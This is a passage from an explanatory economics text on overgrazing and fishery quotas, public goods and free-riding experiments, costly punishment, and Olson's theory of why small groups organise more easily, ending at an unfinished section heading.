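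The pasture model leaves out lasting damage, because it assumes the grass recovers every season however many animals eat it. A fish stock may not recover every season, and heavy fishing in one year can reduce the catch for decades. Physical collapse is therefore a real danger in some fisheries, and Hardin's alarm was reasonable on this point.

### Taxes and quotas

A corrective tax makes each user pay for the harm they do to others. With two herders and 60 animals, one more animal costs the neighbour $30, so the right tax is $30 an animal. Each herder then stops adding animals when *x* = 90 − *N* instead of 120 − *N*, and both choose 30. Under open access, the whole $60 loss from one more animal falls on other people, so the tax has to be $60, and newcomers stop arriving once there are 60 animals.

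The tax produces the best total, but it leaves the herders worse off unless they get the money back. Each earned $1,600 when both overgrazed. With the tax, each sells animals worth $1,800, pays $900 and keeps $900. The money has to be returned in equal shares, whatever the size of their herds, because a refund for each animal would cancel the tax. This potential loss may be one reason people who use a resource often resist a tax that would improve it.

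A tradable quota limits the number of animals directly. Suppose the village issues 60 permits, one for each animal, and gives each of the two herders 30. Neither can add an animal without buying a permit from the other. Grazing an animal now means giving up what its permit would sell for, which discourages grazing much as the tax did, except that the money stays among the herders. If one herder can make more from each animal than the other can, both gain when that herder buys permits from the other.

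Permits also give their holders a reason to defend the limit. Each holder's animal is worth $60 when 60 permits are in use but only $40 when 80 are, and the pasture as a whole yields $400 less. Somebody still has to choose the right number of permits and enforce it. If a village issued 100, it would do no better than if five herders each decided for themselves how many animals to graze.

If the village limited only the total, without individual shares, and shut the gate after the sixtieth animal, herders would race to get theirs in first. Hardin later observed that limits on a fleet's total catch or on fishing days lead to vast overinvestment in boats, as crews compete to catch fish quickly. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Slowing the race to fish*, describe the same race in fisheries around the world. Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017) reports that their study of 39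 US fisheries found that individual quotas slow the race.

### The evidence from fisheries

Fisheries offer the largest test of these ideas, because many governments have introduced *catch shares*, which divide a fleet's total quota among individuals or groups. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) compared 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, 121 of which had tradable quotas by the end. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its previous maximum. By that definition, about 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003. Those with tradable quotas were about half as likely to be collapsed as the rest.

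Countries do not choose fisheries for quotas at random, so the raw comparison could mislead. The three researchers therefore compared quota fisheries with others from similar ecosystems or with similar species. Collapse was about 7 percentage points less common under quotas, and the gap widened by roughly half a point a year, enough to cancel the worldwide trend towards collapse. They estimated that only 9% of fisheries would have been in collapse by 2003 if all of them had switched to quotas in 1970. That estimate deserves much less confidence than the comparison, because it applies an average from 121 fisheries, many of them in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, to the whole world.

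The study also could not separate the effect of individual shares from the effect of having a limit at all. Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues (2012), in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, addressed this with data on 345 fish stocks, mostly for the years 2000 to 2004:

| How managers controlled fishing | Stocks that the fleet over-exploited |
|---|---|
| Catch shares | 9% |
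| A quota for the whole fleet only | 13% |
| Limits on effort, such as days at sea | 41% |

Most of the difference is between stocks with a quota and stocks without one, and individual shares account for little of it. Catch shares kept catches closer to the quota from year to year, but Melnychuk and colleagues found no sign that either kind of quota left more fish in the sea. A fishery's region mattered more than anything else they examined. The small effect of individual shares is roughly what the pasture model predicts, since the number of permits determines how much grass is left and trading them mainly determines whose animals eat it.

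The condition of a fishery can also affect whether a government introduces quotas, either because the fishery is thriving and there are profits to share out or because it is failing. Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, found that fisheries which later adopted quotas were already following different trends from the rest, which is a serious problem for simple before-and-after comparisons. Their data cover more than 800 species in 170 national fishing zones over 50 years. They adjusted for other changes over time, and also used a country's adoption of quotas in other fields, such as forestry and hunting, to predict whether it would adopt them for fish. The second method works only if countries with quotas in other fields don't also protect their fish better in other ways, which is open to doubt.

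With these corrections, Isaksen and Richter still found that quotas lowered the probability of collapse, by around 7–8% on average. The benefit took about a decade to appear and then grew, reaching 11% after 20 years and 21% after 26. The benefit was larger where fishermen could trade their quotas, where the law protected ownership well, and for valuable or fast-growing species. In the small group of fisheries with direct estimates of fish numbers, the pattern was similar but too uncertain to count as evidence by itself.

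Quotas seem to prevent collapses without increasing fish numbers on average. This may be because tradable quotas help depleted stocks and make no difference to healthy ones, an explanation from a later study that Isaksen and Richter cite. The evidence supports firm limits on the total catch more strongly than trade in shares of it. Trade and individual shares have a better record on profits and safety. Even restricted trade may bring some of those gains. Liu, Pincinato and colleagues (2024) found that individual quotas raised productivity and some fish prices in Norway's coastal fisheries, where the rules severely limit who can sell a quota to whom.

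### Common property and open access

The main criticism of Hardin is that he confused open access with common property. Under open access, there is no rule on who may use a resource or how much. Common property belongs to a group, which can shut out others and set limits for its own members. Hardin's pasture was open access, but he called it a commons, a word that in England had long meant land with rules. The Daily Omnivore's *Tragedy of the Commons* (2012) quotes the economists Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop, who objected in 1975 that common property is not "everybody's property".

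On most English commons, only certain people had the right to graze animals, usually because they held land or a house in the village. Many villages also had *stints*, which fixed the number of animals each person could graze, and local courts fined those who exceeded them. Some allowed a villager to graze only as many animals in summer as his own land could feed through the winter. These rules did not always work, and Lloyd's stunted cattle may well have come from places where the rules had failed. But many commons lasted for centuries, and most ended when landowners enclosed them, often by Act of Parliament.

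Hardin's favourite later example contains the same confusion. His encyclopedia entry for Econlib, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, describes satellite photographs from 1974 of a dry region in northern Africa. They showed an irregular dark patch of 390 square miles, which investigators on the ground found to be a fenced private ranch with plenty of grass. Its owners moved their animals each year among five sections, so each section had four years to recover. Outside the fence, where nobody owned the land and nomads could graze their animals freely, the ground was almost bare. The example compares private property with open access, and doesn't include a common with stints or its own five-year rotation.

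The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, irrigation systems, forests and mountain pastures that groups of users had managed for generations. She found that many groups had avoided ruining the resource without private ownership or state control. The successful groups usually had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, members who watched one another, and penalties that began small and rose with repeated offences. She also found groups that failed, so her work shows that users can solve the problem, but not that they generally will.

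Hardin later said he should have called his essay "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons", and in the encyclopedia entry he accepted that stinting, or limiting how many animals each person could graze, had protected some of the old English pastures. He still thought everything depended on the quality of the managers, and asked who would watch them.

Part of his argument still holds after the correction, because keeping strangers out does not by itself prevent overuse. If eleven villagers closed their pasture to everyone else but set no limit on their own herds, they would still keep 110 animals and lose more than two-thirds of what the land could yield.

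## Why do people free-ride on public goods, and how much do they do so in experiments?

If the eleven villagers do agree to limit their herds, somebody has to count the animals and fine anyone who cheats. Every villager benefits from that work, including those who do none of it, so the rule that protects a common-pool resource is itself a public good. In the 1950s economists worked out how much of such a good a group should pay for, and why its members would probably pay for less. Since the 1970s researchers have tested that prediction by giving people real money to keep or share.

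### What a public good is worth

Paul Samuelson published the condition for the right amount of a public good in 1954. *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) recounts that the two-and-a-half-page article met strong criticism but led to a large body of research.

Someone buying bread stops when another loaf is worth less to them than its price. With a public good, everyone uses the same unit, so its value to the group is the sum of what each member would give up for it. The group should stop adding units when that sum has fallen to the cost of one more:

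**MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MRT.**

The marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the amount of other goods a person would give up for one more unit of a good. The marginal rate of transformation (MRT) is the amount of other goods it takes to produce that unit.

Suppose three households live on a dark street, and a lamp costs $85.

| | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Worth to Cora | Worth to all three |
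|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lamp | $80 | $60 | $40 | $180 |
| Second lamp | $60 | $45 | $30 | $135 |
| Third lamp | $40 | $30 | $20 | $90 |
| Fourth lamp | $20 | $15 | $10 | $45 |

They should buy three lamps, because the third is worth $90 to them together and the fourth only $45. If each household shopped alone, the street would stay dark, since even the first lamp is worth no more than $80 to any one of them.

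To apply the condition, the neighbors have to find out what the lamps are worth to each household. Suppose they ask each one and split the bill in proportion to the answers. If everyone is honest, Ben pays $85 for three lamps that are worth $135 to him, a gain of $50. If he claims not to care about lamps, the other two households still buy two, and he gets $105 worth of light for nothing. But if all three households make that claim, they get no lamps. Samuelson saw this problem and wrote that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals".

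Splitting the bill equally doesn't make everyone honest either. Cora would have to pay $28 for a third lamp worth $20 to her, so she has a reason to understate its value to keep the street from buying it. Bread doesn't have this problem, because people who pretend not to want it go without. Subscription television avoids it too, but its price turns away people who could have watched at no extra cost to anyone.

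### The contribution game

Most experiments use a simple game in which the experimenter already knows what the good is worth. Each of four players has 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared fund, without knowing what the others will do. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever gave it. A player who gives *g* tokens therefore ends up with

20 − *g* + 0.4 × (all the tokens in the fund).

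A player who gives a token gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6. The other three players also get 0.4 each, so the group receives 1.6 tokens for every token given. By Samuelson's condition, the players should give everything, because the four returns add up to more than the one token given. But a player who cares only about money compares that token with their own return of 0.4.

| Other players who give all 20 | Earnings from giving nothing | Earnings from giving all 20 |
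|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 |
| One | 28 | 16 |
| Two | 36 | 24 |
| All three | 44 | 32 |

Giving nothing always earns a player 12 tokens more than giving everything, so it is a dominant strategy. If everyone follows it, each player ends with 20 tokens instead of 32. The return per token determines which game the players are in, as the price of a filter did in the lake example. With four players, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the return is between 0.25 and 1, deadlock if it is below 0.25, and harmony if it is above 1.

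### Dykes and cures

In this game the contributions add up, as donations to a fund do. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other ways they can combine. Under the *weakest-link* rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anybody contributes. For example, if each landowner on an island maintains one stretch of the dyke around it, the sea comes in at the lowest point. Under the *best-shot* rule, everyone gets the largest contribution. If several laboratories look for a cure for a disease, one success is enough for everybody and a second adds little.

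The temptation to free-ride differs in each case. Let *b* be the amount each of the four players receives per unit of the good (0.4 above).

| How contributions combine | The group gains from another unit if | A player gains by giving if |
|---|---|---|
| They add up | *b* > 0.25 | *b* > 1 |
| Weakest link | *b* > 1 | *b* > 1 and the others give as much |
| Best shot | *b* > 0.25 | *b* > 1 and the others give little or nothing |

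Raising the whole dyke by one unit takes one token from each of the four landowners. If that is worthwhile for the group, it is worthwhile for each landowner, provided the others contribute too. With *b* at 1.6, a landowner whose neighbours each give 20 tokens ends with 32 by also giving 20, and with 20 by giving nothing. This is a stag hunt, like the lake where one unfiltered farm could kill every fish.

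One player can pay for the cure on everybody's behalf. If *b* is 0.8, one player's 20 tokens would bring the group 64 but return only 16 to that player, so selfish players leave the disease uncured. If *b* is 1.6, each player would rather pay alone than go without a cure, but would prefer that someone else paid, because the one who pays ends with 32 tokens and the others with 52. This makes it a game of chicken, like the lake that needed only one filter. If contributions added up, a return of 1.6 would be enough to make everyone give. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that groups undersupply best-shot goods more than ordinary public goods, and weakest-link goods less.

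Hirshleifer also used the weakest-link rule to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. That may be right, though people in danger may also care more about their neighbours. It isn't always obvious which rule applies. AI safety, for instance, would be a weakest-link good if one careless developer could cause a disaster for everybody.

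In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found that laboratory players free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Players moved one after another, so later players could see what earlier ones had given. This makes a weakest-link good much easier to provide than it is when many people must act at once.

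### How much people give

Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, distinguished a weak version of the free-rider hypothesis, in which groups provide less of a public good than would be best for them, from a strong version, in which they provide practically none. Before testing the hypothesis, the researchers sent their design to a panel of experts, nearly all of them economists. Five of the six who made predictions said theory supported the strong version, although on average the six expected real people to give about 20%.

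In the basic experiment, 32 high-school students in Wisconsin each had 225 tokens, worth one cent apiece if they kept them. A token in the fund produced 2.2 cents for a group of 80, so less than 3% of its cost came back to the giver. A student who kept everything was sure of $2.25, and if all 80 gave everything, each would get $4.95. The students gave 42% of their tokens on average. Marwell and Ames then varied the conditions:

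| Version | Share of tokens given |
|---|---|
| Basic experiment | 42% |
| The fund pays almost nothing until it reaches a threshold | 51% |
| Students who had taken part before, with tokens worth twice as much | 47% |
| Tokens worth five times as much | 28–35% |
| Students must spend the fund's earnings together, on something for their dormitory floor | 84% |
| Graduate students in economics | 20% |

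The economists made the paper famous, but there were only 32 of them, all in their first semester. They were also older than the high-school students, so it is hard to say how much studying economics explains their results. They did think about the choice differently. More than three-quarters of the other participants said that a fair person would give about half or more, while over a third of the economists either refused to say what was fair or gave answers too complicated to classify.

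The result for larger stakes matters more for applying these findings outside the laboratory. Giving fell when each token was worth five cents, though the size of the drop depended partly on which interviewer made the phone calls. Marwell and Ames accepted that people would probably stop giving if the stakes were high enough.

Hardly anyone in these experiments made the choice more than twice. When people play for many rounds, they give less and less. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of 12 experiments in which average contributions began at 40–60%. By the final round, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing, and many of the rest gave almost nothing. The strong hypothesis fails in the early rounds but nearly holds by the last. The decline is very common but not universal. Cartwright and Singh (2025), in *Sustained Cooperation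 in a Public Good Game*, found that contributions in Guyana held steady and even rose.

### Return per token and size of group

People often assume that large groups free-ride more than small ones. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, pointed out that people in a larger group might give less because each member's return from a contribution is lower, or because of the group's size itself. For example, if a token in the fund produces three tokens for the group regardless of its size, each member gets 0.75 tokens in a group of four but 0.3 in a group of ten.

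Isaac and Walker varied the return on contributions and the group size independently to separate their effects. People gave less when the return was lower. When the return stayed the same, groups of ten gave no less than groups of four, and if anything slightly more.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the test to groups of 40 and 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, most of whom played for up to three points on their course grade instead of cash. At a return of 0.3, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed at higher rates than those of four and ten. At 0.75, group size made no significant difference, according to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*.

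One plausible explanation is that givers care about how much good they do. At a return of 0.3, the giver always loses 0.7 of each token given, but the token produces a total of 1.2 tokens for a group of four and 30 for a group of 100. Few real public goods become so much more valuable as the group grows. More often each member's share of the benefit shrinks, and Olson's account of large groups relies partly on this. The experiments show that group size alone doesn't make people selfish, but they don't refute this part of Olson's argument.

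### Why giving declines

A player who gives nothing may be selfish, or may expect others to give nothing. To distinguish the two, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich play the four-player game once. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. For one randomly chosen member of each group, this table determined the actual contribution. Someone who cared only about money would write 21 zeros, whatever they expected from the others.

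Thirteen students, or about 30%, did that. Twenty-two, or half, were *conditional cooperators*, who offered more when the others gave more. Six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then offered less as the others gave more, and three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most of the rest offered somewhat less than the others gave.

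This mixture is enough to produce the decline. Suppose a group has one free-rider and three players who each match what the other three members gave on average in the previous round. If those three players start at 10 tokens each, they each give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third, 2 in the fifth and about a quarter of a token by the tenth. Contributions would also decline in a group with no free-rider if each member gave 90% of the previous round's average, falling from 10 tokens to just under 4 by the tenth round.

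Another explanation for the decline is that people start out confused and learn that keeping their tokens pays more. Some probably do, but this explanation doesn't fit these students very well. All 44 had answered ten test questions about the payoffs correctly, and when they filled in a hypothetical table after the experiment, their answers were almost the same as before.

If half of people give only when others do, their expectations of others matter a lot, and those expectations seem to be too low. The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Science*, with more than 100,000 people in 125 countries. Each was paired with an anonymous stranger from their own country, and 69% cooperated even though it cost them money. They guessed that only 47% of their compatriots would do so. Larger groups may be harder to reassure than pairs, but the result suggests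 that some people hold back because they underestimate how many others would cooperate.

One way around this is to let people promise a gift that takes effect only if enough others give. *Boosting prosocial behavior through conditional giving* reports an online experiment with 15,600 people in 42 countries, in which people gave more to charity when they could attach such a condition.

### Paying to punish

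Giving less in response to a free-rider hurts the other givers too, as retaliation did on the lake. Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to each round, in which players saw what the others had given and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Each penalty point took away 10% of what the target had earned in that round. The first point against a player cost one token, and later points cost more, so ten points cost 30 tokens in total.

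Suppose three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing. The free-rider earns 44 tokens and the others 24 each. If each giver spends one token on a penalty point, the free-rider is left with 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by giving. But each giver would save a token by leaving the punishing to the other two. Punishment is therefore also a public good, and a purely selfish player would never pay for it.

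Fehr and Gächter made sure that punishing could not pay off later. In some sessions they reshuffled the groups after every round. In others the groups stayed together, but players could not trace anyone's behaviour from one round to the next, and everyone knew that the tenth round was the last. The 112 students gave the following amounts out of 20:

| | Average without punishment | Last round without punishment | Average with punishment | Last round with punishment |
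|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

When groups stayed together and students could not punish each other, 53% of them gave nothing in the last round. When the same students could punish each other, 82.5% gave all 20 tokens in the last round. The further a student's contribution fell below the group's average, the more the others punished that student, and most of those punished gave more in the next round.

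Punishment costs both sides money, so groups at first earned less with it than without it. The fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round onwards, and about 20% more by the last round. The reshuffled groups earned more with it only in the last two rounds.

People seem to punish free-riders out of anger more than calculation. In a 1999 working paper, Fehr and Gächter compare this anger to that of American drivers during the 1979 fuel shortage, who fought people who pushed into petrol queues. One driver was shot dead. Anger can make a threat of punishment credible even when carrying it out does not benefit the punisher, but it can also lead people to punish the wrong person.

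Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Here a penalty point cost one token and took three from the target. These are the average contributions in six of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
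| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish made no significant difference. Students everywhere punished free-riders, but in some cities they also punished people who had given at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this *antisocial punishment*. Students gave less in cities where there was more of it (rank correlation −0.90). Much of it looks like revenge, because students who had just lost tokens to punishment were more likely to punish generous players in the next round. They could not see who had punished them, but they could reasonably guess that it was a generous player.

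Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging. These comparisons cover only 16 groups of students, so they can't separate the effects of law and civic norms from those of other differences between the countries. But they do show that results from Zurich and Boston generalize poorly to other places.

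Herrmann and colleagues ran the same game with different groups of people. Alsobay and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied the rules instead, testing 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. That effect depended a lot on how the rules were combined. For example, how much a longer game improved it depended on whether the players could talk.

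Large groups are not necessarily an obstacle to cooperation. Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2021) found that, at the same return per token, punishment improved results more in groups of 40 than in groups of four.

### From students to firms and states

The strong free-rider hypothesis fails as a general account of how people behave, because many give at first and some will pay to punish those who don't. Its mistake is to assume that people care only about their own money. The weak version holds up well, since groups without punishment nearly always give much less than would be best for them, and they give less when the return per token falls. For conditional cooperators, who would rather give if the others do, the contribution game is a stag hunt. A credible assurance that the others will give may therefore be enough to persuade half of a typical group, but the free-riders will still need a reward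 or a penalty.

The amount people give in the laboratory is a doubtful guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Roggenkamp (2025) compared people's choices in a related game with their actions on climate change and found no correlation in either of two samples, according to FORRT's *Growth and inequality in public good provision*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

There are further reasons for doubt in the case of firms. Managers who contribute to a public good are mostly spending their shareholders' money, and the stakes are far larger than a few dollars. A firm that gives everything while others free-ride may lose its market to them, whereas a student in an experiment only goes home with less money. Firms and states may also be able to protect only themselves, an option the standard game leaves out. Malthouse and colleagues (2026) gave people that option in *The private solution trap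 in collective action problems across 34 nations* and found that those who started with more contributed proportionally less to the public solution. Poorer players often ended up with no protection. Groups did better when some members contributed early and others followed.

Punishment is also harder between states than between students in a laboratory. The students all have the same power to punish and do so anonymously, whereas a small state that sanctions a large one can expect retaliation. If informal punishment works best where the law is already strong, as Herrmann and colleagues suggest, it will be least reliable among states, which have no police force above them.

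Other differences favour cooperation. Firms and states can negotiate for months, sign contracts, inspect one another and deal with the same partners for decades, none of which the students in Zurich could do. In the standard game, no player gets back more than 0.4 of a token for each one contributed. Firms and states differ in size, however, and a large one may receive enough of the benefit to justify paying for the whole good alone.

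## Why do small groups organise more easily than large ones?

Mancur Olson built a theory of groups on the possibility that some members gain enough from a public good to pay for all of it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that self-interest keeps people in large groups from organising to pursue an interest they share. A farmer gains from a higher crop price whether or not he paid dues to the lobby that won it, and his dues are too small to decide whether the lobby wins. Olson was arguing against a belief then common among economists, political scientists and Marxists, that people who share an interest will organise to pursue it much as one person pursues a private interest.

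Olson argued that large groups struggle to organise even when their members agree completely on what they want and how to get it. He pointed out that few organisations command as much loyalty as the nation-state, yet no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

### When one member will pay

Suppose a good costs *C* and is worth *V* to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction *F* of that gain. Buying the good alone pays for that member if *FV* is greater than *C*, or

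**_F_ > _C_/_V_.**

Suppose a public good is worth $1,000 to a group and costs $300. A member gains from buying it alone only if their share of the benefit is more than 30%. A member with a 40% share will pay the $300 because they get $400 in return, and the others get the remaining $600 of benefit for free. If a hundred members have equal shares, each would get only $10, so none of them will spend $300, although the group would be $700 better off if one of them did.

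Olson distinguished three types of group, which this good can illustrate:

| Type of group | Defining feature | Example | Does it get the good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | At least one member gains by paying the whole cost | One member has a 40% share | Probably, even without organising |
| Intermediate | Nobody would pay alone, but members notice whether others pay | Five equal members, who gain $200 each | Perhaps, if they can coordinate |
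| Latent | No member's contribution noticeably affects any other member | A hundred equal members, who gain $10 each | Not without coercion or a separate reward |

In the group of five, two members could split the bill and each come out $50 ahead, but both would rather be among the three who pay nothing. If all five share the cost, each owes $60, and if one drops out, the other four owe $75 each. They will notice and may stop paying too, which gives each member a reason to keep paying. In a group of a hundred, each member would owe $3, and one dropping out would add only three cents to each remaining share.

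A member who pays alone usually buys too little for the group. On the dark street in the previous section, lamps cost $85 each and no household would buy one by itself. If lamps cost $35, Ana would buy three, because the third is worth $40 to her and the fourth only $20. Ben and Cora would each have bought fewer than three on their own, so they buy none. Nobody buys a fourth lamp, although it would be worth $45 to the three households together.

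Ana spends $105 on the lamps and gains $75 after that cost, while Ben gains $135 and Cora gains $90 without paying anything. Ana gains the least even though she values the lamps most. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, meaning a mismatch between costs and benefits, not a moral wrong.

Small size helps a group less when its goal is to raise prices. If five firms lobby for a tax break, a sixth that does nothing doesn't hurt them, though they would welcome its help. If the five cut production to raise the price, the sixth can expand and take their sales. Nearly every firm therefore has to join, so each can hold out for better terms. The same few companies, whether they make steel or AI models, may lobby together easily but struggle to limit their output together.

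### How large groups get organised

Many large groups still organise. Olson attributes this to *selective incentives*, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who do not. The clearest example is the closed shop, a workplace that employs only union members. By the early 1960s, roughly 95% of unionised American workers worked under rules that made it hard to avoid joining the union, or at least paying dues.

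A closed shop needs a union to enforce it, so compulsion cannot explain how the first unions began. Olson noted that they were small and local, in trades such as printing and shoemaking, and so could form without compulsion. Once they existed, they could make membership compulsory and grow. Other unions attracted members with private benefits. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in 1851 and the first large national union in Britain to last, paid its members when they were ill, out of work or retired.

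The American Medical Association offered doctors technical journals, conferences and help against malpractice suits. Olson argued that its political power was a by-product of these services. He suggested that university professors had no comparable lobby because they got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies.

The best test in the book is the American Farm Bureau, which began as a network of county associations that gave farmers access to government advisers. It had 466,000 members in 1921. In the following years it won popular farm laws, but an agreement restricted how much the advisers could do for it, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000. Membership later grew to more than 1.5 million as state bureaus set up insurance companies and cooperatives that reserved many of their benefits for members. If farmers had joined for the lobbying, membership should have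 risen in the 1920s. But farm incomes were poor in those years, so some farmers may have left to save the dues.

One weakness of the by-product theory is that a company which sells only insurance has no lobbyists to pay for, so it should be able to charge less than an organisation that also lobbies. An organisation can fund political work from the services it sells only if it has some protection from such rivals. The farm cooperatives had favourable tax treatment, and the medical societies had influence over who could work in a hospital.

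Large groups can also organise as federations of small ones. People who know each other can shame or exclude a free-rider, and this social pressure is a selective incentive. A national body can reward local branches for using that pressure on its behalf. Many national unions did this by giving their branches expert advice and a strike fund. The approach works less well when branches grow to a thousand members, as many had by the time Olson wrote.

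### Who pays for NATO

NATO gave Olson a chance to test the theory on a small group with very unequal members. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treated the deterrence of a Soviet attack as a public good for the allies. They predicted that countries with larger economies would spend a larger percentage of their income on defence, and compared 14 members in 1964. These are nine of them:

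| Country | National product | Share spent on defence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $569.0 billion | 9.0% |
| West Germany | $88.9 billion | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | $79.5 billion | 7.0% |
| Italy | $43.6 billion | 4.1% |
| Belgium | $13.4 billion | 3.7% |
| Denmark | $7.7 billion | 3.3% |
| Turkey | $6.7 billion | 5.8% |
| Portugal | $2.9 billion | 7.7% |
| Luxembourg | $0.5 billion | 1.7% |

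Across all 14 countries, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, which is statistically significant but moderate. With so few countries, leaving one out can change the result a lot. The correlation would be 0.73 without Portugal and 0.36 without the United States. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so much of its army served Portugal's own purposes. The American figure also included forces that had little to do with Europe.

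A more convincing result came from NATO's shared depots and pipelines, which the allies paid for by agreed percentages. The pattern reversed for these, and smaller countries tended to pay a larger share of their income (rank correlation −0.54). The method of payment can explain part of the reversal. A country that receives 2% of the alliance's benefit gets back two cents for each dollar it spends on its own forces. If it pays 2% of every joint project, it gets that same two cents of benefit for only two cents of each dollar spent, and will support any project worth more to the alliance than it costs. But most of the facilities were also in continental Europe and brought money to their host countries, so the agreed percentages may not be the only cause.

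Olson and Zeckhauser thought that lecturing the small allies would achieve little, because those allies were following their national interests. Threats would not do much better, because a large country that withheld its forces would lose more than a small ally would, and could gain at most a small addition to the common defence.

The correlation weakened after the late 1960s, when NATO began to rely less on nuclear retaliation and more on conventional forces. American missiles could deter an attack on Denmark about as well as an attack on the United States, but Danish tanks mainly protected Denmark. Later economists therefore treated defence as partly a public good and partly a private one. In 2025 Poland and the three Baltic states spent a larger share of their income on defence than the United States did. They are close to Russia and have more to fear, but if defence were purely a public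 good, Estonia would still do best to leave the whole job to the United States, whose economy is hundreds of times larger.

### Three claims about size

Olson concluded that the larger a group is, the less it will do for its common interests. He reasoned that in a larger group each member gets a smaller share of the gain, others are less likely to notice if one member defects, and organising takes more resources. Critics have found exceptions to all three claims.

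Each member's share shrinks as a group grows if the members divide a fixed sum, such as a tax rebate. But a flood siren worth $400 to each resident is worth that much however many people live in the town, so a resident who would pay $300 for it in a hamlet would also pay in a city. Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, credit this objection to several writers, including John Chamberlin in 1974 and Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell in 1988. These writers argued that larger groups will provide more of a good if all members can enjoy it in full.

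Olson had considered the possibility that one member of a large group would gain enough from a good to pay for it alone. He dismissed it as trivial in practice, because the things large groups want usually cost far more than any one member would gain. That is true of a national tariff campaign, but one resident might gain enough from a warning siren to buy it for the whole town. Even then, a larger group may fall further short of the best amount, since each unit would benefit more people. Later theorists also found that if sharing a good makes it even slightly less useful to each person, the amount provided eventually falls as the group grows.

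Whether anyone notices a defection depends on information as well as the size of the group. On the lake, the threat of permanent retaliation could restrain even a thousand owners if everyone could see every filter and no filter broke down. Olson accepted that a group could make defection more noticeable by publishing who had paid, but he doubted that groups did much beyond that.

Olson also argued that even unselfish members of a large group would not contribute, because nobody would notice the benefit of one person's contribution. He compared such a member to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. This argument is mistaken when small benefits add up, as the benefits of each filter on the lake do. In laboratory experiments, large groups also gave at least as much as small ones when each member's return per token contributed was the same.

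Larger groups are harder to organise if everyone has to take part, but Oliver and Marwell's theory of the *critical mass* starts from the observation that a few committed or wealthy members are often enough. If one person in a thousand cares enough to pay for a lawsuit that would help everybody, a group of 100 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. The larger group has this advantage because a lawsuit costs about the same however many people benefit, which isn't true of a pension scheme, whose cost grows with its membership.

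### When numbers win

Esteban and Ray found that larger groups can have the advantage even when the winners must divide a prize among themselves. In their model, groups compete for a prize, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort. The result depends mostly on how quickly effort becomes harder to contribute as a person gives more of it. For someone with plenty of credit, the thousandth dollar is about as hard to give as the first, but the tenth hour of campaigning in a week is harder to spare than the first.

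Their equations give a group of 80 people the following chances of beating a group of ten:

| Cost to a member of one more unit of effort | If the winners divide the prize | If every winner enjoys it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 11% | 50% |
| Rises in proportion to effort | 50% | 74% |
| Rises with the square of effort | 67% | 80% |

The top row is closest to Olson's assumptions, and the small group does well there if the winners divide the prize. With each row down, the ten members find it harder to add to what they already do, while the 80 can each easily do a little. This may be why the poor, who have more time than money to give, tend to campaign in large groups, and why tariff lobbies are small and rich. Esteban and Ray offer these examples as illustrations and did not test them with data.

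Even if the larger group wins more often, each of its members gets less on average than a member of the smaller group when the prize is divided. The larger group's advantage in winning depends on people needing almost no effort to start contributing. If taking part means finding a meeting or filling in a form, members of a very large group may not bother for a tiny share of a divided prize.

### A few firms and the public

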